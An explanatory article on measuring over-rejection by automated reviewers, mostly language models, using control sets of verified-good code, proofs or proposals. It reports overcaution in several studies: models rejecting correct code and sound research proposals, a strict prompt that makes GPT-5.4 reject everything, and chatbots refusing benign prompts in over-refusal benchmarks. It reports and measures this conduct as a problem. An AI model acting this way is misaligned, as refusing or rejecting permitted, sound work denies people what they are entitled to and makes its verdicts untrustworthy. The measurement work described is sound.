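# Control sets of verified-good artefacts for measuring over-rejection by automated reviewers

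## What is a control set of verified-good artefacts?

A control set of verified-good artefacts is a small collection of work that independent evidence has shown to be correct. Developers give it to an automated reviewer to see how much of it the reviewer wrongly rejects. An artefact here is any piece of work under review, such as a function, a software patch, a test suite, a mathematical proof or a scientific paper. An automated reviewer is any system that judges artefacts without a human. Many of these systems are large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots.

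A reviewer can make a mistake by accepting a defective artefact or by rejecting a good one. Over-rejection is the tendency to reject good artefacts, and its consequences differ from those of a missed defect. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a benchmark of hardware code, warns that as false alarms accumulate, engineers stop paying attention to the reviewer altogether. When a reviewer filters training data for an AI system, wrongly rejected solutions never reach the training set.

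### What a reviewer produces

The simplest output is a verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave language models a written requirement and a Python function and asked whether the function met the requirement, yes or no. Mahmud's reviewers read a specification and one module of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and returned "correct", "buggy" or "abstain", with a confidence and a short reason.

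Other reviewers write comments without stating whether the work passes. A review agent on a software project may leave five comments on a proposed change, and an automated referee may return two pages on a manuscript. Someone must set a rule for which comments count as a rejection, such as any that allege a functional fault, and the resulting rejection rate depends on that rule.

An executable check is a program that runs on the artefact and returns pass or fail. Ordinary test suites do this, and language models can now write such programs too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write them from the same instructions and environment that someone solving the task would receive. In this setup, the finished program is the reviewer being tested. The same program judges every candidate, so if its code contains a mistaken assumption, it rejects every valid solution that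 departs from that assumption.

### A run with twenty functions

An artefact is "verified-good" if it meets its stated requirements and the evidence for this comes from a source other than the reviewer under test. A clumsy or slow function qualifies if the requirements don't cover elegance or speed.

Suppose a team wants to know whether its code reviewer rejects sound work. It picks 20 functions from its own code base, each with a written requirement, and confirms that each function is correct by running an extensive test suite and having an engineer who did not write it read the code. The team removes anything that might reveal the answer, as Mahmud did with file names and telltale comments. It then submits the functions one at a time, using the reviewer's usual prompt and settings, and records each output.

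The reviewer accepts 18 of the 20 functions and rejects two. It rejects one for mishandling negative numbers, although the requirement limits the input to positive ones. It rejects the other for an off-by-one error at the end of a loop, but the engineer who traces the loop finds no such error. Both count as false rejections. If either objection had exposed a real fault, the team would have had to remove that function from the control set. The team has measured a 90 percent acceptance rate and a 10 percent false rejection rate without using any defective functions.

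Finding out how well the reviewer catches faults does take defective artefacts. Say the team adds 20 functions with a known bug in each, and the reviewer rejects 17 of them. All 40 outcomes then fit in a two-by-two table:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good artefact** | 18 (correct acceptances) | 2 (false rejections) | 20 |
| **Defective artefact** | 3 (missed defects) | 17 (catches) | 20 |

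Each of the main rates stays within one row:

- acceptance rate = good artefacts accepted ÷ all good artefacts = 18/20 = 90 percent
- false rejection rate = good artefacts rejected ÷ all good artefacts = 2/20 = 10 percent
- catch rate = defective artefacts rejected ÷ all defective artefacts = 17/20 = 85 percent

When one artefact holds several known defects, as a paper with several planted errors does, the catch rate can be calculated per defect instead of per artefact. A control set fills only the upper row. The false rejection rate differs from the share of rejections that are wrong, which is calculated down a column. That share is 2 of 19 here, and it would be lower if the team had added 200 buggy functions instead of 20, even if the reviewer behaved the same way.

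Reviewers may also abstain, run out of time or return unparseable text instead of accepting or rejecting an artefact. Suppose a reviewer accepts 17 of 20 good functions, rejects two and abstains on one. If the team keeps the abstention in the denominator, the acceptance rate is 85 percent and the false rejection rate is 10 percent, with the abstention making up the other 5 percent. If the team drops it, the rates become 17/19 and 2/19, or 89.5 and 10.5 percent. Dropping abstentions makes a reviewer look better than it is if it abstains on the cases it finds hard.

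Mahmud defines the false rejection rate as the fraction of correct modules that the reviewer judges buggy, so an abstention does not count as a false rejection. However, the accuracy score in the same benchmark treats abstentions and invalid outputs as wrong. Yin and colleagues also keep missing programs, timeouts, crashes and malformed outputs in the denominator and give them no credit. Under their rules, a program that catches an internal error and returns "fail" has made a valid decision, although it may never have finished its check, so some apparent rejections are breakdowns. Depending on the model, explicit "fail" results made up 57.1 to 100 percent of the valid solutions that were not accepted, and the rest were non-decisions. If a report gives separate counts of accepted, rejected and undecided artefacts, readers can calculate any of these rates.

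### One error, several names

Researchers use this same two-by-two table but label it differently, because either class can be called "positive". *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance*, a paper on medical classification, notes that the choice is arbitrary and depends on the application. The natural positive class is "buggy" for a tool that looks for bugs and "valid" for one that certifies solutions.

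Jin and Chen treat correct code as positive, so a false negative is a correct program that the model rejects and a false positive is a buggy program that it accepts. Mahmud treats buggy code as positive. The rejected correct program would then normally be called a false positive, but Mahmud reports the errors as false rejection and false acceptance, which are hard to misread. Yin and colleagues also treat valid work as positive, and their true positive rate is the share of it that a program accepts. Someone who compares "false positive rates" across such papers without checking the definitions may be comparing missed bugs with false alarms.

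The table below converts the terms and gives the figures from the 40 functions above. Its last column treats a defect as the disease that a diagnostic test detects.

| Quantity in the example | Jin and Chen | Mahmud | Yin and colleagues | Diagnostic testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, 90% | 100% − false negative rate | 100% − false rejection rate* | true positive rate | specificity |
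| False rejection rate, 10% | false negative rate | false rejection rate | 100% − true positive rate* | false positive rate |
| Catch rate, 85% | 100% − false positive rate | 100% − false acceptance rate* | true negative rate | sensitivity |
| Missed defects, 15% | false positive rate | false acceptance rate | 100% − true negative rate* | false negative rate |

*Only if the reviewer reaches a decision on every artefact.

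Two figures that the table equates can still differ because of averaging. Yin and colleagues compute the share of valid solutions accepted within each task, then take the mean over tasks. If one program accepts all nine valid solutions to one task and another accepts none of the three valid solutions to a second task, this method gives a true positive rate of 50 percent, while pooling the twelve solutions gives an acceptance rate of 75 percent.

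### Where the idea comes from

Laboratory scientists have long run their procedures on material whose result they already know. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them resistant to antibiotics. The assay includes a positive control, which is an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely, and a treatment with no compound, in which biofilm should grow unhindered. If either gives an unexpected result, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

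The untreated case is a negative control, where the procedure should find no effect. A control set serves as the negative control for a reviewer that looks for defects. Hunter and colleagues show that scientists use the term "negative control" loosely. Some mean a group that receives no intervention, some a group on the usual treatment, and some a separate population that should produce no response. A control set resembles the last of these. In the laboratory, negative controls serve mainly to reveal when results may be unreliable. In one study of brain stimulation, some participants who received no stimulation still showed a significant change in response accuracy, which is a reason to read the changes in the treated groups with caution.

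The acceptance rate on a control set estimates the reviewer's specificity, a measure from diagnostic medicine, with a defect standing for the disease. Researchers were assessing the sensitivity and specificity of syphilis tests in the early 1900s, and Yerushalmy (1947) expressed both measures in simple statistical terms in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct diagnosis in a positive case, and specificity is the same probability in a negative one.

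Yerushalmy's work also shows why the artefacts need to be verified. To compare types of chest X-ray, investigators had to know which people showed signs of tuberculosis, and they could find that out only from the X-rays, "in a sense, a vicious circle". They also couldn't rely on a single expert. Five specialists read films of the same group of more than 1,200 people, and on the conventional large film one marked 56 people as positive and another marked 100. One reader's first pass missed 22 percent of the cases that the same reader called positive on a second look at the same films. Yerushalmy partly addressed the problem by combining independent readings, for example by counting a case as positive only if at least three of the five readers had marked it. A control set has the same circularity if the evidence that its members are good comes from the reviewer being tested.

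By 1960 a federal laboratory in Georgia had something close to a control set. *Evaluation of tpcf-50 Test And Other TPCF Tests For Syphilis Diagnosis*, by Bossak, Duncan and colleagues, describes the laboratory's bank of frozen blood serum from donors in known clinical categories, kept for evaluating new syphilis tests. One category consisted of apparently healthy people who presumably had never had syphilis. Three versions of a newer test reacted to serum from 13.5, 13.8 and 21.5 percent of 326 such people, while an older, more expensive test reacted to 2.8 percent. For the version it ran itself, the laboratory put code numbers on the specimens so that its staff would not know the earlier results.

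Those figures are false alarm rates only to the extent that the donors were free of syphilis, which Bossak and colleagues no more than "presumed". The rate also varied with the sample. The version that had reacted to 13.8 percent of donors reacted to 15 of a further 263 in the same category, or 5.7 percent. The bank also held harder cases, including patients with leprosy and people without clinical signs of syphilis whose blood had reacted in other tests.

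The closest equivalent in current AI research is the over-refusal prompt set. Training chatbots to decline harmful requests can make them also decline harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written safe prompts, and traced many false refusals to models' oversensitivity to particular words. In 2025, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which expanded the method to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. According to *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), OR-Bench reports its result as a "false rejection rate", though the model is rejecting requests rather than pieces of work.

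Researchers still build on both sets. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) adapts OR-Bench to criminal law and to French and German. The original refusal detector worked only in English, so the researchers compiled new keyword lists from model outputs in the other two languages. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) computes an over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts refused, on 913 of OR-Bench's hard items and reports rates of 1.33 and 1.86 percent for two models. Its detector compares the opening of each answer with stock refusal phrases. This kind of detector can miss an evasive answer that doesn't use those phrases, so a low rate may partly reflect missed refusals. Evaluators of reviewers that write comments have the same problem, because they must also infer rejections from prose.

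These sets usually pose each prompt once and on its own. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* objects that they show how often a model refuses, but not whether a small rewording with the same meaning would change its response. Similarly, a single pass over a control set can't show whether a reviewer that accepts a function would reject it after someone renames a variable.

XSTest also contains 200 unsafe prompts, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports refusals separately for the safe and unsafe prompts. A model that answers every request would score 100 percent on the 250 safe prompts, just as a reviewer that approves everything would on a control set.

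## Why does a high catch rate not show that a reviewer is reliable?

A program that rejects every artefact catches 100 percent of the defects without opening a file. It also rejects all the good work, but its catch rate doesn't show this because the rate is calculated only from defective artefacts. On the 40 functions in the earlier example, it would beat the team's reviewer by 20 catches to 17.

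Some of the programs in VerifierBench rejected every candidate solution. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had twelve language models judge research proposals, and the model that did best under ordinary instructions rejected all 641 sound proposals under stricter ones. Most over-strict reviewers are less extreme, so their high catch rates are easier to mistake for skill.

### What happens when a reviewer becomes stricter

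Suppose the team's reviewer gives each function a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and rejects any function that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the reviewer stricter. A function that fails at a threshold of 5 also fails at 3, along with any function that scored 3 or 4. So the catch rate and the false rejection rate can both rise, or stay where they are, but neither can fall. With invented scores for the 20 good and 20 defective functions, the results might look like this:

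| Reject at a score of | Defects caught | Good functions rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Catch rate + acceptance rate − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 8 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 6 or more | 13 | 1 | 65% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 2 | 85% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 3 or more | 19 | 7 | 95% | 35% | 0.60 |
| 1 or more | 20 | 14 | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| 0 or more | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

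The reviewer's ability to tell good functions from bad ones is the same in every row. When the threshold moves from 5 to 3, the reviewer catches two more bugs but also rejects five more good functions. Someone who saw only the catch rate rise from 85 to 95 percent would conclude that the reviewer had improved.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates, with the false rejection rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the reviewer rejects nothing, and ends at the top right, where it rejects everything. If the reviewer separates good work from bad well, the curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner.

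A reviewer that ignores the artefact and rejects 85 percent of everything at random catches 85 percent of defects, but also rejects 85 percent of good work. On a plot of catch rate against the rate of rejecting good work, such a reviewer lies on the diagonal. The catch rate gives only the height of a point on this plot, so a catch rate of 85 percent doesn't show whether the team's reviewer is better than random.

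### A single score for both rates

The last column of the table is the catch rate plus the acceptance rate, minus 1. If the reviewer never abstains, this equals the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. A reviewer that rejects at random with probability *p* has a catch rate of *p* and an acceptance rate of 1 − *p*, so its score is *p* + (1 − *p*) − 1 = 0. This includes reviewers that reject everything (*p* = 1) or approve everything (*p* = 0). On a small set, a random reviewer may score slightly above or below zero by chance.

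The score is known as Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it for diagnostic tests in 1950, although C. S. Peirce had published the formula in 1884. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals the vertical distance between a reviewer's point and the diagonal of the ROC plot. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing language models that judge the output of other models. They also show what it measures in practice. If a share *x* of the work from some source is defective, a reviewer with catch rate *C* and false rejection rate *F* rejects this share of it:

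*C* × *x* + *F* × (1 − *x*)

The difference between two sources' rejection rates equals the difference between their defect shares multiplied by (*C* − *F*), the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate. Suppose 30 percent of one code generator's functions are defective and 10 percent of another's. A reviewer with *C* = 0.85 and *F* = 0.10 rejects 32.5 percent of the first generator's work and 17.5 percent of the second's, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15. A reviewer that rejects everything has a rejection rate of 100 percent for both generators, which hides the gap completely. The calculation assumes that the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on both sources, and Collot and colleagues note that this can fail when a model judges output from itself or a related model.

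The score, however, doesn't show which kind of error a reviewer makes more often. A reviewer that catches 95 percent of defects and accepts 55 percent of good work scores 0.50, and so does one that catches 55 percent and accepts 95 percent. The score also weighs the two rates equally even when one kind of artefact is far more common. In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations. The judge with the higher score, 0.61 against 0.49, caught 16 more violations but wrongly flagged 64 more harmless answers. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a missed violation and a false alarm each do, which the score doesn't take into account. Collot and colleagues advise inspecting the separate error rates as well.

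### One hundred errors planted in psychology papers

Many evaluations report only the catch rate, which is the vertical coordinate of the ROC plot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including statistical mistakes and faulty causal claims. The first batch was too easy, so in later versions Litvak also deleted information whose absence a careful reader would notice, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. A language model then compared each system's comments with the planted errors and counted the matches.

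| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
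| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Litvak did not measure false positives. The papers had other flaws that nobody had catalogued, so a comment that matched no planted error might still have been correct. The top system would score 71 whether most of its 512 comments were sound criticism or mistakes. Running the systems on the original papers would not have shown which comments were false positives either, since nobody had verified that those papers were good.

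Ranking the systems by errors caught gives almost the same order as ranking them by number of comments, with only the top two swapped. Litvak observes that the more successful systems raised more issues overall, so part of the ranking may reflect how readily each system objects. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which studies an earlier code-reviewing model from OpenAI, describes the same effect in human ratings, where long critiques that cover many points tend to score higher on finding a particular bug and on completeness. For that reason, the raters also recorded invented bugs and nitpicks. The number of comments can't explain all of Litvak's results, however, because GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote 192 more comments than the version with high reasoning but caught five fewer errors.

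The ranking does show that the leading system was better at bringing up this kind of planted error than the last one, since a gap as wide as 71 to 30 is unlikely to be luck. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few errors, which rules out most comparisons in the middle of the table. The systems also missed different errors. Together they caught 93, and the seven that none of them caught were all deletions.

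Pooling the systems also makes the review stricter, though. If any system's objection counts, adding a system can add catches and false alarms but cannot remove any. The eleven systems in the table wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, including any duplicates. The results cannot show which system an editor should trust, because that depends on how many of those comments were wrong. Litvak proposes that experts check each comment by hand.

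Testing on real defects does not solve this problem either. In March 2026, Roman Gushchin, a Google developer, announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. It had found 53 percent of a set of 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers later fixed. Gushchin wrote that false positives were "much harder" to measure and asked for "a decent vetted set of officially perfect commits", which would be a control set. Stoakes (2026), a kernel maintainer, replied in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that the tool was useful but noisier than another one he had tried, and he doubted that the kernel contained any perfect commits. However, a control set needs only commits that meet their requirements.

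### SoundnessBench and the stricter prompt

SoundnessBench includes proposals with high and low soundness, so it shows how making a reviewer stricter affects both its catch rate and its over-rejection rate. Ho and colleagues started from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were confident and largely agreed, labelled those with an average soundness of at least 3 as high and those with at most 2 as low, and dropped the rest. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. This left 641 proposals with high soundness and 458 with low.

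Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt described what makes a proposal strong or weak and asked for a detailed justification, a label and a confidence rating. In the aggressive prompt, Ho and colleagues cast the model as a strict conference official and told it to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling, and to prefer "low" if information was incomplete or ambiguous. The table gives the results for four models and the average of all twelve. Here a catch is a low-soundness proposal that the model rejects.

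| Model | Standard: catch rate | Standard: acceptance rate | Standard: summed score | Aggressive: catch rate | Aggressive: acceptance rate | Aggressive: summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 0.39 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 94.8% | 0.32 | 94.4% | 18.8% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 0.25 | 72.2% | 66.4% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7% | 98.1% | 0.18 | 76.4% | 60.4% | 0.37 |
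| Average of twelve | 26.0% | 91.8% | 0.18 | 80.1% | 36.2% | 0.16 |

On average, the aggressive prompt raised the catch rate, the share of weak proposals rejected, from 26 to 80 percent. It also raised the share of sound proposals rejected from about 8 to about 64 percent, and the summed score fell slightly. A developer who tracked only the catch rate would have recorded a large improvement.

The catch rate also ranks the models misleadingly. Under the aggressive prompt, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version come first with 100 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 comes tenth. By the summed score, Opus comes first, while GPT-5.4 scores the same as a program that rejects everything. The gains for Opus and Gemini 3 Flash show that new instructions can change what a model looks for as well as how much doubt it tolerates. The instructions may also have pushed GPT-5.4 to its extreme result. The proposals were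 condensed extracts and nearly all lacked some information, so a model that took the instruction about incomplete information literally had a reason to reject them.

Only one system in the benchmark, ScholarEval, had a real threshold. It retrieves earlier literature and rates an idea's soundness from 0 to 10. Ho and colleagues tested different minimum ratings on 350 proposals for which it found enough literature. With a minimum of 5 or 6, it accepted every proposal. With a minimum of 7, it still accepted nearly everything, rejecting 2.9 percent of the weak proposals. Raising the minimum to 8 made it reject 34.0 percent of the weak proposals, but also 26.7 percent of the sound ones.

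The 64 percent figure depends on labels that record conference reviewers' opinions, and the models may have spotted flaws those reviewers missed. To check this, Ho and colleagues kept only the sound proposals whose papers had earned an oral or spotlight presentation, which requires a further round of selection. The average rejection rate under the aggressive prompt fell only to 61.3 percent. The conference reviewers had also seen full papers with results, while the models saw only plans, so twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, one researcher per proposal. The models rejected 67.5 percent of the proposals these researchers labelled sound. Individual labels may well be wrong, but label errors are unlikely to account for most of the rejections.

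Ho and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4's verdicts depended on the method at all. They took 100 high-soundness proposals and replaced the datasets and evaluation metrics with ones from a different field, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. The model had approved 77 percent of the originals, but it approved 1 percent of the altered versions. The drop is informative because the model had approved most of the originals. Under the aggressive prompt, GPT-5.4 had approved no proposal in the whole benchmark, so a 0 percent approval rate on the altered versions would not have shown whether the changes affected its verdicts.

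The test also shows how much a catch rate depends on the choice of defects. GPT-5.4 rejected 99 percent of the proposals with planted mismatches, but under the standard prompt it rejected only 64.6 percent of the proposals that conference reviewers had found weak. An experiment that measures success in the wrong field's units is easier to spot than an unfair comparison or a missing control.

### What over-rejection costs

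False alarms take time to check, and repeated ones lead people to skip the warnings. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 45 percent of developers frequently saw AI comments that the code's author had not interacted with. One developer recalled that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". The code's author may have read a comment and fixed the code without replying, so an unanswered comment isn't necessarily wrong. But once people stop reading comments, the catch rate measured in a test overstates the share of bugs they learn about. If they read a random half of the comments from a reviewer that catches 85 percent of bugs, they learn of about 42 percent of the bugs.

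OpenAI designed its own code reviewer around this concern. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because in their view people bypass a noisy system. They wanted the reviewer to make comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

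Suppose a real bug wastes 60 minutes if nobody catches it, a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of harm. If *p* is the probability that a comment is correct, the comment's net value in minutes is 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is above about 21 percent. For a cosmetic issue that wastes 6 minutes, *p* must exceed 94 percent. The same reviewer can therefore be too strict about cosmetic issues and too lenient about serious bugs.

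Trębacz and colleagues could steer one model between reporting only the most certain and critical problems and sharing as many findings as possible, trading false alarms against catches as a threshold does. They report that programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the comments, but this isn't the share of comments that were correct, because a programmer may ignore a valid warning or give in to a mistaken one. They consider over-sensitive checks acceptable when the reviewer only supplies feedback for training a code-writing model, though they warn that the model may then learn overly cautious habits.

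False rejections do more damage when someone acts on them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a control group of correct programs. These were the reference solutions to the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, all of which pass their unit tests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to label each solution correct or incorrect and supply a corrected version of any they labelled incorrect. The researchers ran the tests on the returned code and averaged three runs.

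Given the problem description, GPT-4o accepted 42.07 percent of the correct solutions in the control group and Gemini accepted 66.67 percent. The prompt may have encouraged objections, since the models were instructed to answer "incorrect" if the code required any changes, even if it worked. But on a separate set of 492 AI-written solutions, slightly more than half of them wrong, GPT-4o had the higher overall accuracy, at 68.50 percent against 63.89. Those accuracy figures alone would not have shown how often GPT-4o rejected working code.

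The code that the models returned failed the tests in 9.96 percent of cases for GPT-4o and 12.40 percent for Gemini. Without the problem description, the failure rate reached 24.80 percent. If all of the broken versions followed a rejection, GPT-4o broke the code in about one in six of its false rejections and Gemini in more than one in three. Gemini rejected good code less often than GPT-4o but, by that estimate, was more likely to break it when it did. Some of the failures were clerical, because Cihan and colleagues counted answers with faulty indentation or formatting as broken code. About 5 percent of answers across the whole study had such faults, which would explain around half of GPT-4o's failures if they were spread evenly.

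This study used versions of GPT-4o from November 2024 and Gemini 2.0 from December 2024, which are nearly two years old and several generations behind current systems. Their rates are weak evidence about today's reviewers, but an unnecessary correction from any model can still break working code.

Cihan and colleagues nevertheless regard false rejection as the lesser error, because it mainly inconveniences the author, whereas a missed bug enters the product. That holds if authors recognise a mistaken objection and leave their code alone. One commenter on the Linux news site LWN argued that they won't always. A reviewer that catches half the bugs could still make the code worse if its convincing but wrong comments lead developers to add twice as many. Another commenter, Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, called the worry overblown and had yet to see Sashiko insist on fixing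 a bug that wasn't there. Neither had counted how often authors change correct code after a mistaken review.

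## How often do language models reject correct code, and why?

*RTLReviewBench* includes newer models than the two that Cihan and colleagues tested. The best reviewer in that benchmark rejects fewer than 2 percent of correct hardware modules, but GPT-5.4 rejects 29 percent and GPT-4.1 rejects 59 percent.

### Twelve reviewers and 114 pairs of hardware modules

Mahmud built the benchmark from matched pairs, each with one correct and one defective module for the same specification. Both modules compile and have the same inputs and outputs, but only the correct one passes a simulation test. In 97 of the 114 pairs, the defective module is a real failed attempt by a code-writing model. Engineers inserted the fault by hand in the other 17. The modules are short, from 6 to 134 lines. A reviewer saw the specification and one module at a time, never both, and had no tools for running the code.

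Mahmud began with 120 pairs and dropped six after finding that the "defective" module in each did the same job as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs had accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs. The table covers the remaining 114 pairs.

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right | Typical answer length (tokens) |
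|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 94.7% | 555 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% | 477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% | 431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 84.2% | 620 |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 82.5% | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% | 70 |
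| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 45.6% | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% | 79 |

Eleven of the twelve reviewers miss at most 3.5 percent of bugs, so false rejections account for most of the difference between them. GPT-4.1 misses fewer bugs than either version of Claude Haiku, but it rejects 67 of the 114 correct modules, while each version of Haiku rejects two.

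Altogether, the reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, a ratio of 5.5 to 1. Llama accounted for 30 of the misses. Without Llama, the counts are 278 and 29, a ratio of 9.6 to 1.

At least twelve of the 325 rejections were justified. All twelve reviewers rejected one module that was labelled correct but differs from its specification. The specification includes a Karnaugh map, a grid giving the output for each combination of inputs, and the module gives a different output in one cell. Its simulation test didn't expose the difference. Excluding these twelve rejections barely changes the overall results, but in a control set of 20 artefacts, a single faulty one would add 5 percentage points to the apparent false rejection rate of every reviewer that spotted the fault.

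Response length, shown in the last column of the table, may be one reason for the wide spread in rejection rates. It is measured in tokens (words or parts of words) and includes any hidden reasoning. The seven reviewers that typically wrote more than 380 tokens rejected at most 15.8 percent of correct modules, and the five that typically wrote fewer than 100 rejected at least 28.9 percent. Length may partly be a proxy for general ability. Extended thinking didn't lower Haiku's false rejection rate, but Haiku wrote several hundred tokens even without it.

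Mahmud also tested whether artificial bugs are as hard to catch as real ones. Benchmark builders often plant a bug by changing a single operator in correct code. In Mahmud's test, 42 of the designs had both a bug of this kind and a real one. Across all twelve reviewers, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) but only 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8 percent). Mahmud suggests this may be because a swapped operator changes one visible token, while a code-writing model embeds its bug in code that looks right. A team that plants simple bugs may therefore overestimate its reviewer's catch rate. The choice of bugs has no effect on the false rejection rate.

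Some reviewers' verdicts on the same 42 correct modules changed between the two runs. o4-mini rejected six of them in one run and three in the other, while gpt-oss-120b went from eight to ten. Mahmud had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but apparently this didn't make the verdicts fully repeatable. The pooled rejection rate moved only from 22.0 to 20.6 percent.

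### Python programs and three prompts

Jin and Chen used pairs as well. They took more than 700 Python tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and the much smaller QuixBugs) and showed five models each task description with either a correct or a buggy program. They compared three prompts:

- The direct prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no.
- The explanation prompt asked for the same verdict, followed by a short reason.
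- The full prompt asked for the verdict and then, if the answer was no, for a justification and a corrected program.

Each cell below gives the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected under the direct, explanation and full prompts, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 35.0 / 45.0 / 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 32.5 |
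| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 52.5 / 87.5 / 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 40.0 / 32.5 / 62.5 |

The full prompt produced more false rejections than the direct prompt in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with the direct prompt, the explanation prompt raised the false-rejection rate in eight combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. Jin and Chen describe the problem as one of increasing prompt complexity, but their figures suggest a more specific cause in something the full prompt adds, most obviously the request for a fix.

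The longer prompts made GPT-4o reject many more correct programs while accepting only slightly fewer buggy ones. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 under the direct prompt to 451 under the full one, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. That is at least 14 extra false rejections for each additional bug caught. On HumanEval, Youden's J (the catch rate for buggy programs plus the acceptance rate for correct ones, minus 1) fell from 0.71 to 0.27, so the full prompt made GPT-4o much worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones, as well as stricter.

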